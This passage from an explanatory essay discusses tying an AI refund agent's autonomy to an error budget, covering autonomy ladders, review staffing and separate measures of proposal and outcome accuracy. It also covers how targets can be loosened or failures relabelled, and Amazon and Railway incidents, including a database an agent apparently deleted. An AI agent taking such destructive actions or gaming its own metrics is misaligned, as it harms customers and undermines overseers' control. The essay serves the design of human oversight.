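The function g never falls as the remaining budget rises, so an agent with more budget left has at least as much freedom. The company expands the agent's powers while the budget is healthy, moves decisions back to people as the budget shrinks, and stops expanding those powers when the budget is gone. This deals with the refund agent's main problem, because narrowing its powers reduces the harm from its everyday mistakes, whoever caused them, and needs no new release.

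Telukunta and colleagues don't specify the form of g or its thresholds. They also count policy breaches and cost overruns against the same budget, so the shop would still need its separate list of failures with a budget of zero.

Telukunta and colleagues don't compare agents whose autonomy followed their error budgets with agents whose autonomy stayed fixed, and they leave controlled simulations to future work. They classified 62 published failures of AI agents and found that 82% involved weaknesses at more than one level, such as the agent itself and the people supervising it. They also examined the documentation of 22 tools for running agents and scored 35 companies' agents from public descriptions. These studies support their view that companies govern agents unevenly. All 35 agents landed in the lowest of five maturity bands, while budget-controlled autonomy belongs to the highest. The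 agents scored that low mainly because the companies had published no controls on how agents affect one another, so the scores are weak evidence of how companies use error budgets.

Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, proposes a broader autonomy budget for agents that write software. It has three parts: money, risk and human attention. A task may go ahead only if it fits within all three, and the best plan is the one with the highest value after subtracting its cost, its expected losses and the staff time it needs:

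value of a plan = expected useful output − λ × cost − μ × expected loss − ν × human attention

Each organisation chooses the weights λ, μ and ν for itself. No experiment has tested this proposal either. Its advantage over the CASE formula is that it sets a separate limit on attention. When the refund agent loses autonomy, the shop reduces its risk but uses more staff time, and a budget that counts only failures doesn't include that time.

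Bhati has good reason to treat review as scarce. Bhati cites a study of more than 100,000 developers in which autonomous coding agents raised the number of saved code changes by 180% but the number of releases by only 30%. Bhati attributes the gap to later stages such as review and testing, which did not speed up as much. At Google, a typical change already takes its author about an hour of active work between sending it for review and submitting it.

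### A ladder for the refund agent

The shop could turn the idea into three levels of autonomy:

| Budget left | What the agent may do | Wrong outcomes in the past 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | Settle claims up to £200 alone | Fewer than 540 |
| 20% to 50% | Settle claims up to £50 alone and propose the rest | 540 to 864 |
| Less than 20% | Only propose, with staff deciding | More than 864 |

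The limits should apply to the size of the claim, not just the payment. If the ladder restricted only payments, an agent on the lowest level could still reject a valid £80 claim by itself.

These thresholds are much stricter than they look. An agent that is wrong exactly 3% of the time meets its target, but it uses up its whole budget in any 30 days, so it could never act alone. It would have to keep its failure rate below 1.5% to settle £200 claims alone, and below 2.4% to settle £50 claims. The shop would in effect have replaced its 97% target with one of 98.5%. If the shop instead restored the full budget on the first of each month, the same agent would lose some autonomy halfway through every month and the rest six days before the end, then regain all of it when the next month began.

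Setting the levels by burn rate is more sensible. The shop could let the agent settle £200 claims at a burn rate of up to 1 and £50 claims at a burn rate of up to 1.5. Above 1.5, the agent could only propose settlements. An agent on target would keep its full powers, and the current agent, with a burn rate of 1.33, would be on the middle level.

Whichever measure it uses, the shop has to allow for chance. Suppose the agent's true failure rate is 2%, which belongs on the middle level of the original ladder. An audit of 400 tasks would put it there only about half the time. The other audits would make it look good enough for £200 claims or bad enough to lose all autonomy. Staff's work would change every few weeks for no reason. The shop could lower the agent's powers after one bad audit but raise them only after two good ones, each using a separate sample.

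### Who reviews 36,000 proposals

On the lowest level, staff have to check every proposal. At three minutes each, 36,000 proposals take 1,800 hours a month, the work of 12 people at 150 hours each. At £15 an hour that costs £27,000, compared with £45,000 if staff decided every claim from scratch. The agent would still save money, but far less than the shop expected.

The middle level takes much less staff time. If a tenth of claims are above £50, staff review 120 a day, which takes six hours. Moving to the lowest level multiplies that by ten, to 60 hours a day, and the change may have to happen within a day of a bad audit. A shop that can't find ten times as many reviewers at short notice can't use the lowest level, even if its policy includes it.

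The monthly average also hides the busiest periods. In an hour with 120 requests, six people would have to review without a break. Telukunta and colleagues state the condition as an inequality:

human capacity × gain from tools ≥ variety of agent behaviour

The "gain" comes from anything that helps people supervise more, such as good summaries or a system that sends them only unusual cases. They insist that the condition must hold at peak load and that a company should not deploy an agent until it does. They admit that the variety of an agent's behaviour is hard to measure precisely. For the refund agent, hours of review are a workable substitute.

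If the shop had only four reviewers, working a total of 600 hours a month, they could properly check 12,000 proposals in that time. Another 24,000 customers would have to wait, or the reviewers would have to spend one minute on each proposal instead of three. People who approve correct proposals all day are likely to start approving everything. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) reports that Amazon's top security engineer thinks human review of AI breaks down because people are "not terribly consistent". That is one engineer's opinion, though human review of the coffee-ordering agent also missed real defects.

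Selective review is usually a better use of the same people. The shop's judge flags about 2,189 tasks a month, of which 1,152 are real mistakes. If the payment system held flagged claims until staff had reviewed them, the review would take about 109 hours a month. Staff who recognised every mistake they saw would cut the number of wrong outcomes from 1,440 to 288. The judge may miss a new kind of mistake, so the shop should still send all claims of an affected type to staff after a serious fault. Bhati similarly recommends matching the amount of review to the risk of each change.

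### Mistakes that disappear from the figures

Review improves customers' results without improving the agent. Suppose that at the lowest level, staff catch three quarters of the agent's wrong proposals. Of 1,440 mistakes, they correct 1,080, and 360 reach customers. After a month, the share of wrong outcomes is 1%. The agent appears to have 67% of its budget left, enough to settle £200 claims alone on the original ladder. But it is still wrong 4% of the time, and its mistakes will start reaching customers again as soon as staff stop checking its proposals. Some of its powers would return even before the month ended, as old failures dropped out of the 30-day total.

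Counting the proposals that staff overturn doesn't solve this, because it leaves out the 360 mistakes that staff approved. The count would be 1,080, which would put the agent exactly on its 97% target. It would also fall if reviewers became less careful, so the agent would seem to improve.

The shop should instead save each proposal before a reviewer sees it, and have the weekly audit grade a random sample of them. The auditors shouldn't know what the reviewer decided. Once they have worked out the right decision, they can compare both the agent's proposal and the final outcome with it, at almost no extra cost. That gives two figures:

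| Figure | What it measures | What the shop uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proposals | The agent alone | Deciding how much autonomy the agent has |
| Correct outcomes | The agent and its reviewers together | Checking whether customers get the right decision |

With separate figures, the 4% agent stays on restricted duties until it improves. Managers may then have to choose between paying for review indefinitely, giving the agent fewer kinds of claim to handle, and accepting a lower target. Under the original ladder they would not have had to choose, because the agent would have regained its powers every few weeks.

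### Loosened targets, leftover budget and missing authority

The easiest way to escape a penalty is to change the target. If the shop lowered its target from 97% to 95%, the budget would grow from 1,080 wrong outcomes to 1,800. The agent's 1,440 mistakes would then use 80% of the budget instead of 133%, with no benefit to customers.

Lowering a target can be reasonable if someone takes responsibility for it. GitLab lists one group with a target of 99.79%, which allows about 85 minutes of failure in 28 days instead of 20. The entry gives the business reason, long-term work on how the service scales, and a review date of 30 April 2026, or earlier if the group's share of traffic passes 5%. Teams that want an exception must also explain how much of their error budget spending it covers and what success would look like. The shop could adopt similar rules and keep publishing performance against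 the old target until the exception ends.

A team can get the same result less openly by reclassifying failures. Thurgood anticipates this by requiring a team to work on reliability if mislabelled errors weren't counted but would have pushed the service over budget. The team may continue with features if mislabelled errors were counted even though they didn't affect any users. For the refund agent, the person who changes the definition of a wrong outcome shouldn't be the person whose release depends on it.

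A team should spend leftover budget only when it gets something worth more than the failures. Google wants its services to exceed their targets, "but not by much", which a manager could read as permission to use up whatever remains. Suppose a better model gets only 2% of refund decisions wrong, which leaves 360 wrong outcomes in the budget. Switching to a cheaper model with a 3% failure rate would stay within the target. But at £20 to correct each mistake, the extra mistakes would cost £7,200 a month, or 20p per request. If the cheaper model saves 10p per request, the switch would leave the shop 10p per request worse off, and 360 more customers a month would get the wrong decision.

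Some budgets have no effect because nobody can enforce them. Google calls this "an SLO without teeth". GitLab's policy is fairly lenient, since three months of overspending only "may" lead to restrictions. That leaves room for judgement, but it also allows a team to overspend for a long time.

Managers will sometimes need to override a freeze, for example to launch a feature before a conference. Hilton and colleagues suggest giving product managers a very small number of "silver bullets" for this. Each use counts as a failure and requires a postmortem, so nobody treats it as routine. The shop can avoid some arguments about the agent's autonomy by having the payment system lower the agent's limits automatically and requiring a named manager to raise them. If the agent started failing at two in the morning, the system would then restrict it without anyone having to wake up and make an unpopular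 decision.

### What companies have done after failures

The best-documented recent examples come from Amazon, which disputes much of the reporting. In December 2025, part of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, was disrupted for 13 hours. According to GeekWire, four people told the Financial Times that the disruption involved Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that the disruption affected only the Cost Explorer service and that AWS denies the agent caused it. AWS nevertheless introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems, but did not explain who counted as a peer or whether the rule covered access by agents.

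In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that stopped customers from checking out. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, describes an internal document that initially listed changes made with generative AI as a factor in a pattern of incidents. According to the Financial Times, someone deleted that reference before the meeting to discuss it. Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, wrote that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the site. Rogelberg (2026), in *Proceed with caution*, cites a report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes.

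Amazon denies the report that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers using AI. It says that only one incident involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code. NDTV, citing Business Insider, later reported a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical systems, which required two reviews and written documentation before each change. Both accounts could be true if the reset applied to all engineers, not only those using AI.

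| Case | Restriction | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, December 2025 | Peer review for access to live systems | One disruption |
| Amazon's shopping site, 2026 | Two reviews for changes to 335 systems, as reported by NDTV | A series of outages |
| Railway, 2026 | A 48-hour delay on deletions through its API | The loss of PocketOS's database |

Incidents prompted all three, and none of the accounts mentions an error budget. The case of Amazon's shopping site is the closest to one, because Treadwell complained about the site's availability over a period, not just one failure. But a 90-day reset ends on a date chosen in advance. Under an error budget, the restrictions would last until the site had recovered, which could take more or less than 90 days.

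Reacting to incidents is the right approach for a deleted database, where one case is too many, but it works badly for the refund agent's ordinary mistakes. Forty-eight wrong decisions a day, spread among 1,200 customers, don't stop anyone from checking out or prompt an executive to call a meeting. GitLab has a written budget that can change what its teams work on, but by default it counts server errors, failed background jobs and slow responses, so an agent there could make wrong decisions every day without using any of it.
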